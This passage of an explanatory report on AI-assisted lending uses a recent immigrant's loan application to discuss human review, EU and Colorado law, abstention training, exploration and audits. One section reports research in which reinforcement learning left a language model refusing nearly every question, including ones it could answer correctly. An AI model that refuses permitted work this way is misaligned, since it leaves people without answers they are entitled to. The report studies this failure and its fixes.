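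These limits assume that officers make mistakes equally often about good and bad borrowers. An officer who approved everyone would be wrong about only 30 percent of applicants like the nurse at p = 0.7, which is within the 34 percent limit. But all of those mistakes would be bad loans, so deferring would cost 9.5, compared with 7.0 for refusing. A lender therefore needs to track wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

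### What happens when people overrule an algorithm

Missing outcomes make it hard to measure how good reviewers are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method to address this problem for bail decisions, in which judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

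The judges were overruling an algorithm on ordinary defendants, about whom it presumably had plenty of data, so this finding doesn't show that officers would do badly with the nurse. Her officer also only has to improve on a refusal. Still, the finding is a good reason to care which officer gets her file. If one officer in ten is skilled with unusual cases, a lender that assigns files at random will usually give hers to an officer who isn't.

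People sometimes notice when an algorithm is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a software fault had caused a risk-assessment tool to show call workers some incorrect scores. After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments overall, but the workers were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family to compare it with. To make a similar comparison, an officer would need information such as the nurse's payslips and foreign credit report, because her domestic file is blank.

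Reviewers seem to be much worse at correcting a bias that runs through a whole set of recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI advice, or with an unbiased AI, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, people chose its preferred candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The study controlled the quality of the résumés, so participants often had little else to base a choice on, and they weren't making real hiring decisions. But the nurse's case could also be a close call, and a model that marks down every short credit history has the same kind of bias.

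A recommendation can also change a decision without changing what the reviewer believes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

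This could explain part of the contrast with the university admissions experiment, in which officers who saw a higher score were hardly more likely to admit the applicant. A recommendation gives officers some protection as well as information, whereas a score gives them only information. If the model abstains, an officer may refuse the nurse's loan solely because they would have no recommendation to point to if she defaulted, while nobody would ever find out whether a refusal was a mistake. A lender could counter this by stating in its policy that officers may use other evidence to approve applicants who have no credit file, and by not holding a single default against an officer.

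### What the referral note should contain

An experiment by Bondi and colleagues on wildlife photos shows that what people are told when a model defers to them can affect their accuracy. The combined system should, in theory, have been more accurate than either people or the model alone, but its results depended on the message. Telling people that the model had deferred, without showing its prediction, raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with telling them nothing.

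If that gain carried over to the nurse's officer, adding one sentence to the note would be worth about 0.5 in the cost table, or a quarter of the cost of the review. It may not carry over, because the answer is visible in a photo of an animal but not in a loan file.

A similar message led clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues to undertreat patients, especially clinicians who had never used AI in their clinical work. The two results are compatible if people need to know what an abstention means. In the wildlife study, the message told participants that a photo was difficult, while some clinicians may have read a missing prediction as "no". A lender should probably explain the reason for each referral and train new officers with examples.

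*Stuck on Suggestions* and the studies of overrides both suggest that officers also need independent evidence, and that they should see it before any score. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) makes the advice that accompanies a deferred case part of the learning problem. The table shows what a note written by hand could contain.

| Part of the note | For the nurse |
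|---|---|
| Why the system deferred | Every borrower in the training data had a domestic credit file. She has none, because she immigrated eight months ago. |
| What the missing score means | The system has not assessed her. This is not a sign of high risk. |
| Evidence on each criterion | Payslips show steady income and affordable payments. A foreign credit report covers her past loans. |
| What is still missing | The lender has asked her bank abroad for a letter and is waiting for a reply. |
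| What the officer may do | Approve, refuse, offer a smaller loan or ask for more evidence. |
| The model's score | Left out, unless the lender's tests show that officers decide better with it. |

The officer should also record a reason for the decision. A lender can later compare these reasons with repayments to see which officers judge this kind of case well.

### Limited time and long queues

Officers have limited time to read files. The imperfect detector in the earlier example flagged 1,140 of 10,000 applicants, of whom 160 were actually unfamiliar. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 570 hours, and officers would spend 490 of them on familiar people. Officers who see mostly false alarms may also start to assume that every referral is one. A check for missing credit files creates far less work.

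Queues grow faster than workloads. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and randomly varying review times, the average time from referral to decision is:

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of files that arrive per day and μ is the number that the officer can handle. An officer who can handle 16 files a day takes a quarter of a day on average if 12 arrive. With 15 arrivals the average is a full day, and with 15.8 it is five days. A small change in a confidence threshold could therefore turn a short wait into a long one.

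If officers hurry to keep up, their decisions may get worse. When p = 0.7 and officers are wrong 20 percent of the time, deferring saves 2.1 compared with refusing. It saves only 0.65 when they are wrong 30 percent of the time.

A lender can ration reviews by raising the fee β until the number of deferrals matches the time available. The system then stops deferring the cases where a human seems least likely to help. This works reasonably well for familiar applicants, but the system's estimate of how much a human would help is unreliable for the nurse, so her case could be among the first dropped. It would be safer to set aside some review time for people who fail the record checks. The officers on duty also change from day to day. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies deferral in this setting, though a small lender could just keep a list of which officers have handled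 foreign documents.

### European law

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

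The EU's Court of Justice applied this to credit scoring in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an officer sign off on whatever the score suggests is therefore a weak defense.

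If an officer reads the nurse's documents and reaches an independent view, the decision is much less likely to count as solely automated. But a lender that automatically refused everyone without a credit file would be making solely automated decisions, even if its rule were a single line of code and its AI model had abstained.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

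### Colorado's presumption

If an AI system helped to turn someone down for a loan, job, home or public benefit, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets that person ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. They must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand its limitations and the main factors behind it. The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

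The law covers an AI system only if its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company could easily claim that its staff saw a score and ignored it. Rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make that claim harder to rely on. Under these rules, the state presumes that a score, ranking, classification or recommendation influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or during the decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

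The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the system's output also help. In the rules' example, the company can probably rebut the presumption if the hiring manager saw the scores but also interviewed every candidate and examined work samples, but it cannot if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

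Staney also lists the deadlines. The company must explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. If the person asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, so a lender that uses a language model to summarize files for its officers could not use it for these reviews.

Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were still in draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The experiments on anchoring and biased recommendations give the presumption some support, but the admissions experiment supports its critics.

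California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A company avoids them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a loan officer meets these conditions, the lender's model could fall outside California's rules while Colorado's still presumptively apply.

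Colorado's approach gives lenders a reason to withhold the score when they defer. If the officer reviewing the nurse's file never sees a score, the presumption does not apply. The rules are less clear about a message telling the officer that the system classed the nurse as unfamiliar. The statute exempts administrative routing that does not materially influence the outcome, so a note that only explains why a human has the file may be exempt, but one that made the officer more suspicious might not be.

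The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the state later revised, addressed files like the nurse's. A company that turned someone down because of incomplete information would have had to say so and list what it still needed. It could have ignored new documents until the person requested a human review. But the draft let lenders rely on the adverse action notice they already send under federal law, with some additions about the AI system and the applicant's rights. Those additions did not include the list of missing information, so an applicant for a personal loan might not have received it.

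The adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules may not affect companies immediately. Staney reports that they are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies get 60 days to fix violations. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

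### AI developers' usage policies

A lender that prompts a general-purpose language model also has to follow the developer's terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, employment, housing and insurance. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as finance and employment, unless a human supervises them.

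For consumer-facing uses of AI in high-risk areas, including loan approvals and creditworthiness, Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to check the decision before it becomes final. It also requires the company making the decision to disclose that it uses AI.

These policies apply to every applicant, familiar or not, so a lender can't satisfy them by deferring only the cases that are difficult for its model. They also don't specify how carefully the reviewer must look. An officer who approved a language model's verdict on the nurse after a ten-second glance might comply with a bare requirement for human review, but would be unlikely to notice if the model had counted her blank credit file against her.

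## Training a model to act this way

A developer can add checks and thresholds to a finished model, or train the model to abstain, flag or ask. Training works fairly well for the kinds of unfamiliar cases that the developer can supply as examples. It can't teach a lender's model whether people like the nurse repay, because that requires repayment outcomes, which the lender gets only by lending to some of them.

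### Building abstention into the loss

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) taught a neural network when to abstain while they trained it to predict. They compare this to studying for an exam that covers ten topics but lets students answer any five questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

Their network has a shared body and three outputs. Output f predicts the outcome, and output g, a number between 0 and 1, determines whether the network answers. Output h also predicts the outcome, but only during training, which works as follows:

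1. Choose a target coverage c, such as 80 percent.
2. Run a batch of past cases through the network and calculate the loss ℓ of each prediction by f.
3. Average these losses, weighting each case by g, and add a penalty if ḡ, the average of g, is below c:

L = Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, c − ḡ)²

4. Average L with the ordinary loss of h on every case, and adjust the network to reduce the result.
5. After training, use fresh cases to choose a threshold for g that gives the target coverage. These cases don't need known outcomes.

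Without h, the network would settle on an easy subset of cases before it had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv set the penalty weight λ to 32.

Suppose four borrowers have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. If the network answers for all four, L is 0.6. If it abstains on the last borrower by setting g to zero, the average loss on the other three is 0.13 and the penalty adds 0.08, so L falls to 0.21. Training therefore pushes the network to abstain on that borrower.

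When the network answered 80 percent of a standard set of small photos, it got 0.86 percent of those answers wrong, compared with 1.05 percent for an ordinary network with a threshold on its top probability. Step 5 matters because a network trained to answer 75 percent of photos answered 80 percent of the test photos before the researchers reset its threshold.

This method is unlikely to help the nurse. Output g is trained on past borrowers, all of whom had credit files, so nothing in training connects a blank file with abstaining. The loss also doesn't depend on who the difficult cases are. If a small group in the training data is hard to predict, the model may get the lowest loss by abstaining on everyone in it.

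### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure adds examples of unfamiliar records to the training data and trains the model to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a simple version:

1. Train a model on the familiar data.
2. Collect a varied set of outliers, x′, which need no outcomes.
3. Train the model further on both sets, using the loss below.
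4. Flag new records for which the model's top probability is low.

L = E[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E[ H(U, p(· | x′)) ]

The last term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the model gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, the term is 0.69 if the model assigns yes a probability of 50 percent and 1.52 if the model assigns it 95 percent.

The method worked well even though the training outliers came from different sources than the test outliers. AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.98 on one set of photos and from 0.83 to 0.98 on newsgroup posts. A house-number classifier trained with everyday photos as outliers could recognize emojis as outliers too.

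A lender could use old applications from people without credit files as its outliers, even if it refused them all. But with the costs used earlier, the lender grants loans only above about a 71 percent chance of repayment, so an output of 50 percent would get the nurse refused unless the software treated it as a flag. Hendrycks and colleagues mention training the model to output the actual frequency of each outcome when the outcomes are unbalanced. At a lender where most borrowers repay, this would get the nurse approved. With either target, the lender needs a separate output for "unfamiliar".

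Artificial outliers are easier to get than real ones, but training on them may not teach a model to detect real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on outliers made by adding noise to photos, it memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A model trained on loan files with scrambled fields might similarly learn to detect only scrambling.

In their critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues found that training on real outliers can also fail if they are too unlike the cases the model sees later. Training on everyday photos did not help a model detect handwritten digits. Because outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy, they advise developers to decide whether a model should detect a difference or cope with it. The model may already predict well enough for the nurse's colleague with a three-year-old file, and training it to be unsure about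 recent immigrants could make her worse off.

### Rehearsing with groups left out

A developer can also hide whole groups during training to rehearse meeting strangers. A lender could do this in six steps:

1. Divide past borrowers into groups, for example by region, employer or length of credit history.
2. Leave out one group, fit the model to the others, and score the group left out.
3. Record the model's errors on that group, together with signals such as its confidence.
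4. Repeat for every group.
5. Fit a second model that predicts errors from the signals, and abstain when the predicted risk is too high.
6. Refit the main model on everyone.

Saeed and colleagues built their learned abstention score in a similar way, by fitting a logistic regression to a language model's errors on familiar tasks and on two rehearsal datasets, one of science questions and one of emotions in text. The score transferred fairly well to other shifts.

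The main weakness is that each group counts as roughly one example of a shift. A lender with a million borrowers in ten regions has only ten rehearsals, and all involve people moving between regions the lender knows. A better rehearsal for the nurse's case is to leave the borrowers with the shortest histories out of training. If the model then does badly on people with two to three years of history, it would probably do worse on someone with none, though the rehearsal can't test histories shorter than two years.

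The lender could also blank the credit fields for a random share of past borrowers. The model would learn to predict repayment from salary and employment alone, and the nurse would get the average score of established borrowers with similar jobs. This is better than combining her salary with other people's credit history, though it still assumes recent immigrants repay like established borrowers. The lender would have to keep its check for missing files separate, because blanks would no longer look unusual in the altered data.

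### Refused applicants leave no outcomes

A lender sees how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If a lender refuses everyone without a credit file, it never collects repayment outcomes for them. Retraining on new loans then makes the model's predictions about established borrowers more certain but adds no data on people without credit files.

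Some developers fill the gap by training hiring models to predict the recruiter's own decision, and others by counting every applicant the firm did not interview as a failure (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024, *Hiring as Exploration*). Both methods treat a past refusal as evidence against the applicant. Research cited in the paper found that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

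### Hiring as exploration

The alternative is to deliberately accept some unfamiliar people, partly to learn how well they do. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers trained two algorithms on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview among the applicants of the next 16 months. A supervised algorithm picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring algorithm added a bonus for being unusual:

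s(x) = P(hired | x) + 1.96 · √[ (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) ]

Here x̄ is the average record, and V adds up how much past interviewees varied on each field and combination of fields. The bonus is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which a lender might use to flag the nurse, but in this formula being far from the training data counts in an applicant's favor.

The bonus for a person shrinks as the firm interviews more people like them. Suppose the only field records whether someone is a self-taught programmer, and 20 of the 2,000 people interviewed so far were self-taught programmers. A self-taught programmer gets a bonus of 0.44, and anyone else gets 0.004. After the firm interviews another 100 self-taught programmers, their bonus falls to 0.17.

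| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hire rate was five percentage points lower than the supervised algorithm's, but still much higher than the recruiters'. When the researchers hid applicants' race and gender, the algorithms still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

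The algorithms' hire rates are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants they chose. Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred those applicants' chances from similar applicants whom the firm did interview. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that weren't recorded in the data, but the evidence suggests they hadn't. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones.

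The algorithms could also learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring algorithm picked 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five. And the study mostly measured success by whether managers hired someone, which may reflect the managers' own biases.

A lender can't use the formula to decide how much to explore in the nurse's case because, like the Mahalanobis distance, it fails when a field never varied among past borrowers. The lender would have to decide directly how many loans to make to people like her.

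### Objections to exploring

A lender could object that a bad loan costs far more than a wasted interview. Suppose the lender thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 40 percent of people like the nurse repay. With the costs given earlier, the expected cost is 8.75 for granting a loan and 6.5 for refusing one, so a lender that ignores the value of learning refuses them all.

Twenty exploratory loans would cost an extra 45 on average and would let the lender tell the two cases apart about 99 percent of the time. If the true rate is 90 percent, the lender then saves 6.5 on each later applicant by lending, so the expected saving across both cases is about 3.25 per applicant. The trial recovers its cost after about 14 more applicants. These figures include the harm to good applicants whom the lender refuses, so a lender that counts only its own money would need more applicants to break even.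 A small lender that sees three such applicants a year may never recover the cost.

Stopping too soon is another risk. Even if 90 percent of the group repay, two or more of the first five borrowers will default about 8 percent of the time. A lender that gave up then would go back to refusing everyone in the group, and the early defaults would seem to justify that decision.

The ethical objection is that exploratory borrowers bear risks for other people's benefit. Someone who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record, while the lender and later applicants benefit from what the loan revealed. Participants in a medical trial consent to such an arrangement, but a borrower may not know about it. Approving some applicants at random while refusing others with identical files also looks unfair.

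But refusing everyone harms the people who would have repaid, and they did not consent either. The lender can reduce the risk by asking for documents first, making the loans small and telling applicants about the trial. Exploration seems easiest to justify for interviews and small loans, and hardest where one mistake could ruin someone.

### Why language models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and abstaining is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

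They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and scoring answers as follows:

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for abstaining
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper gives this figure as 2, which doesn't match its own formula. If the model is 60 percent confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

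This is Chow's rule in the form of a test score, so it too works only if the model's confidence is accurate.

### Rewarding abstention directly

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several researchers have used a reward that scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. According to *TIAR* (2026), one such method reduced hallucination rates by 19.1 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can trade accuracy against hallucination by changing the reward for abstaining.

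A scoring rule that suits a rational test-taker can backfire when used to train a model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can end up refusing every question, including those it could answer. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average, because training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, on easy questions as well as hard ones.

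If a is the probability that the model answers, the reward pushes on the model with a force proportional to a(1 − a). Developers usually add a second force, also proportional to a(1 − a), that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and about 0.001 at a = 0.001. So once the model has almost stopped answering, both forces nearly vanish and the model stays that way.

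In live tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters became far less likely to choose to answer a set of questions, with its median probability of doing so falling from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. It could still answer them correctly 94 to 97 percent of the time when forced to. A larger model recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had designed the training mix so that answering every question lost points, and other mixes may not cause this drop.

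The model may also fail to learn the confidence threshold t that the developer chose. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers. When nearly every sample abstains, this rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent confident, regardless of t.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained with fixed rewards can start abstaining too often early in training and never recover. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward as training proceeds, lowering it when the model abstains too often. Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer applies a threshold to that confidence only when the model is in use.

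### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model in much this way. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewards it with:

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 60 percent chance of being right, reporting 60 percent earns 0.36 on average and reporting 100 percent earns only 0.20. The correctness term is necessary, because otherwise the model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues argue that this term should have more weight than RLCR gives it.

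Damani and colleagues trained one of their models on 20,000 questions that each depended on two key paragraphs. They removed neither paragraph from a third of the questions, one from another third, and both from the rest. The table compares this model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

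| Model | Accuracy, familiar task | Calibration error, familiar task | Accuracy, six unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, six unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. A gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for a lender to rely on a threshold, because answers given with 90 percent confidence might be right only 69 percent of the time. The unfamiliar tasks were questions on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, so the results are weak evidence of how well the training would transfer to loan files.

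### Rewarding useful questions

A model that abstains without saying what is missing gives the nurse nothing to act on. *Abstain-R1*, mentioned earlier for its follow-up questions, rewards the explanation as well as the abstention. On unanswerable questions, the model gets 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the problem. On answerable ones, it gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter model, and what happened without the −1 penalty.

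| | Before training | Abstain-R1 | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 68.1% | 82.4% |
| Also identified the problem correctly | 0.6% | 55.1% | 63.8% |
| Abstained on answerable questions | 18.8% | 20.4% | 36.2% |
| Right on answerable questions | 48.8% | 57.2% | 46.1% |

The model learned to abstain far too often when it was trained without the penalty. But the reward that includes the penalty favors guessing when the model can't tell whether a question is answerable. If half of the model's answers to answerable questions are right, abstaining earns more expected reward than guessing only when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60 percent, even if the model would explain the problem correctly.

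The training transferred to two benchmarks outside the training data. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30 to 40 percent on one and from 82 to 91 percent on the other. These gains were much smaller than the gain on questions similar to the training data.

Other methods reward the question itself:

- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the reply raises a fixed model's probability for the correct result. If the reply raises it from 50 to 80 percent, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.
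- *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking and the next highest for a conditional answer, such as "approve if the foreign report shows no defaults".
- *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions that matter to the task and that the person can actually answer. Under this rule, asking the nurse for an old domestic credit report would earn little.

A developer can also improve abstention without retraining. Liu and colleagues found that their models often had information about a missing premise but answered anyway. They monitored the models' internal activations and intervened when the activations indicated that a question was unanswerable. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model's abstention rate rose from 17 to 61 percent, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point.

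### Developers' written standards

AI companies also publish guidance on how their models should handle uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used in training, says its model Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that when a question goes beyond a model's knowledge or available information, the model should "express uncertainty or qualify the answers appropriately".

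Both standards support flagging the nurse's case. But they are general, so a lender would still have to specify which evidence is enough for a loan and when the model should ask or defer.

### A training set of altered files

A lender could teach a language model these rules by altering real files from past borrowers. Each file would appear in several versions:

| Version | Right response |
|---|---|
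| Original file, with a domestic credit report | Give a score |
| Credit report removed | Ask for a report from any country or a letter from a bank |
| Credit report replaced by a foreign one with the same payment record | Use the report, and flag the score because this kind of evidence is unfamiliar |
| Credit report removed, with a note that the applicant can't get one | Defer to a loan officer |
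| Two recent defaults added to the credit report | Give a high-risk score |
| An irrelevant page removed | Same as for the original |
| Only the name and nationality changed | Same as for the original |

The versions with evidence removed are essential. When Abstain-R1 was trained without unanswerable questions, it abstained on only 4.4 percent of the unanswerable questions in tests. Ordinary files matter too. About 70 percent of the questions in Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning were answerable, and Xie and colleagues likewise trained their merchant assistant on both kinds of request.

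Small details in a training example can reveal that evidence is missing. Damani and colleagues kept every example at eight paragraphs so that a model couldn't tell from the length that something was missing. A lender should vary how it removes evidence and reserve some kinds of document for testing. Otherwise the model might learn to recognize only one particular kind of gap.

The model can learn what to do from these labels, but not how likely anyone is to repay, because the foreign report in the third version is invented and the repayment outcome comes from a borrower with a domestic file.

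### Group cues and late outcomes

If unusual files come mostly from one group, a model may learn to abstain when a person belongs to that group rather than when evidence is missing. Suppose 30 percent of training files lack a credit report, and a foreign birthplace is mentioned in 90 percent of those files but only 10 percent of the complete ones. A file that mentions a foreign birthplace then has a 79 percent chance of lacking a report. A model could do well in training by abstaining on everyone born abroad, including people with twenty years of domestic credit history. The altered files, which change only the name and nationality, are meant to prevent this, and they should also change the birthplace.

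Slow feedback is harder to fix. In the language-model experiments, a program or another model could grade each answer immediately. A lender that makes a three-year loan may wait three years for the outcome, and the economy or the mix of immigrants may have changed by then. Missed payments in the first few months are a faster signal, but they don't identify borrowers who get into trouble later.

When outcomes do arrive, there may be too few to justify changing the model. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if it brings a statistically significant improvement on held-out cases from the new group and lowers accuracy on earlier cases by no more than 5 percentage points. This procedure beat the alternatives with their smaller model but was too strict with the larger one, which ended up 0.4 to 1.4 points behind. A lender with only a handful of loans to recent immigrants would probably keep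 its old model for years if it used the same test.

By the time the outcome of the nurse's loan is known, she will have more than two years of domestic credit history and meet the criterion for the original training data. What the lender learns from her loan will help the next nurse who arrives without a credit file.

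## Auditing how a model treats unfamiliar people

An audit can measure how often an evaluator produces an answer for unfamiliar people, how often those answers are wrong, and what happens to people who get no answer. The lender has no repayment outcomes for people like the nurse, so an audit cannot measure error rates for them. The lender's staff or an outside auditor could follow the four steps below.

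### Step 1: Hold out groups and record types

The auditor first lists kinds of people and records that the model has not seen. For hospital data, Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest patients outside fixed criteria such as age, patients temporarily outside the criteria, such as those on a ventilator, and patients with a new disease. A lender's list could include applicants with no credit file, applicants whose file is still too short, and applicants whose kind of job did not exist when the lender collected its data. It could also include unfamiliar documents, such as a payslip that states monthly salary when the others state annual salary.

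The auditor can test the model on people whom the lender excluded from the training data, or remove a group from the data and retrain, as Ulmer and colleagues did with hospital patients. Retraining produces a different model, so the result shows how models trained this way treat unfamiliar people, but is only indirect evidence about the model in use. If the lender merely prompts a general-purpose language model, the auditor can't remove a group from its training data and has to write new files to test it on.

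An audit is more informative if it tests several groups, each less like the training data than the last, instead of one group. Zadorozhny and colleagues trained six detectors on data from patients' last day in intensive care and tested them on earlier days. Patients further from discharge are less like the training data, and five of the six detectors detected them more easily. A lender could run the same test with applicants who have 18, 12, 6 and zero months of credit history. If the model abstains less often at 6 months than at 18, something is probably wrong.

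Before the test, the auditor should fix every threshold and write down the response each group should get. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) audited image classifiers. They fixed their settings before the final test and disclosed that they had already run the test data once.

The auditor then runs the held-out records through the whole system and counts the responses. The table shows invented results. The first three groups are past borrowers, so the lender knows how their loans turned out.

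| Group | People | Scored | Asked | Deferred | Wrong among those scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random established borrowers | 1,000 | 900 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Two to three years of history, left out of training | 400 | 320 | 50 | 30 | 32 |
| One to two years of history, from an old pilot scheme | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| No credit file | 150 | 3 | 120 | 27 | Unknown |

Selective risk is 10 percent for the second group and 5 percent for the first, even though the model scores a smaller share of the second. The last row has no error rate, but it shows that the system scored three people without a credit file, when it should have asked or deferred for everyone in that group. Even one such case means that a check failed.

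Coverage needs no outcomes, so the auditor can measure it for people to whom the lender has never lent. Sahoo and colleagues summarize it as a coverage gap, the overall coverage minus the coverage of the group that gets the fewest answers:

Δ = C − min_g C_g

In the table, overall coverage is 78 percent and the lowest group's is 2 percent, a gap of 76 points. The lender wanted a large gap because it has no basis for scoring people without a file. A gap therefore isn't always a fault, but it is a reason to check what people in the group get instead of a score.

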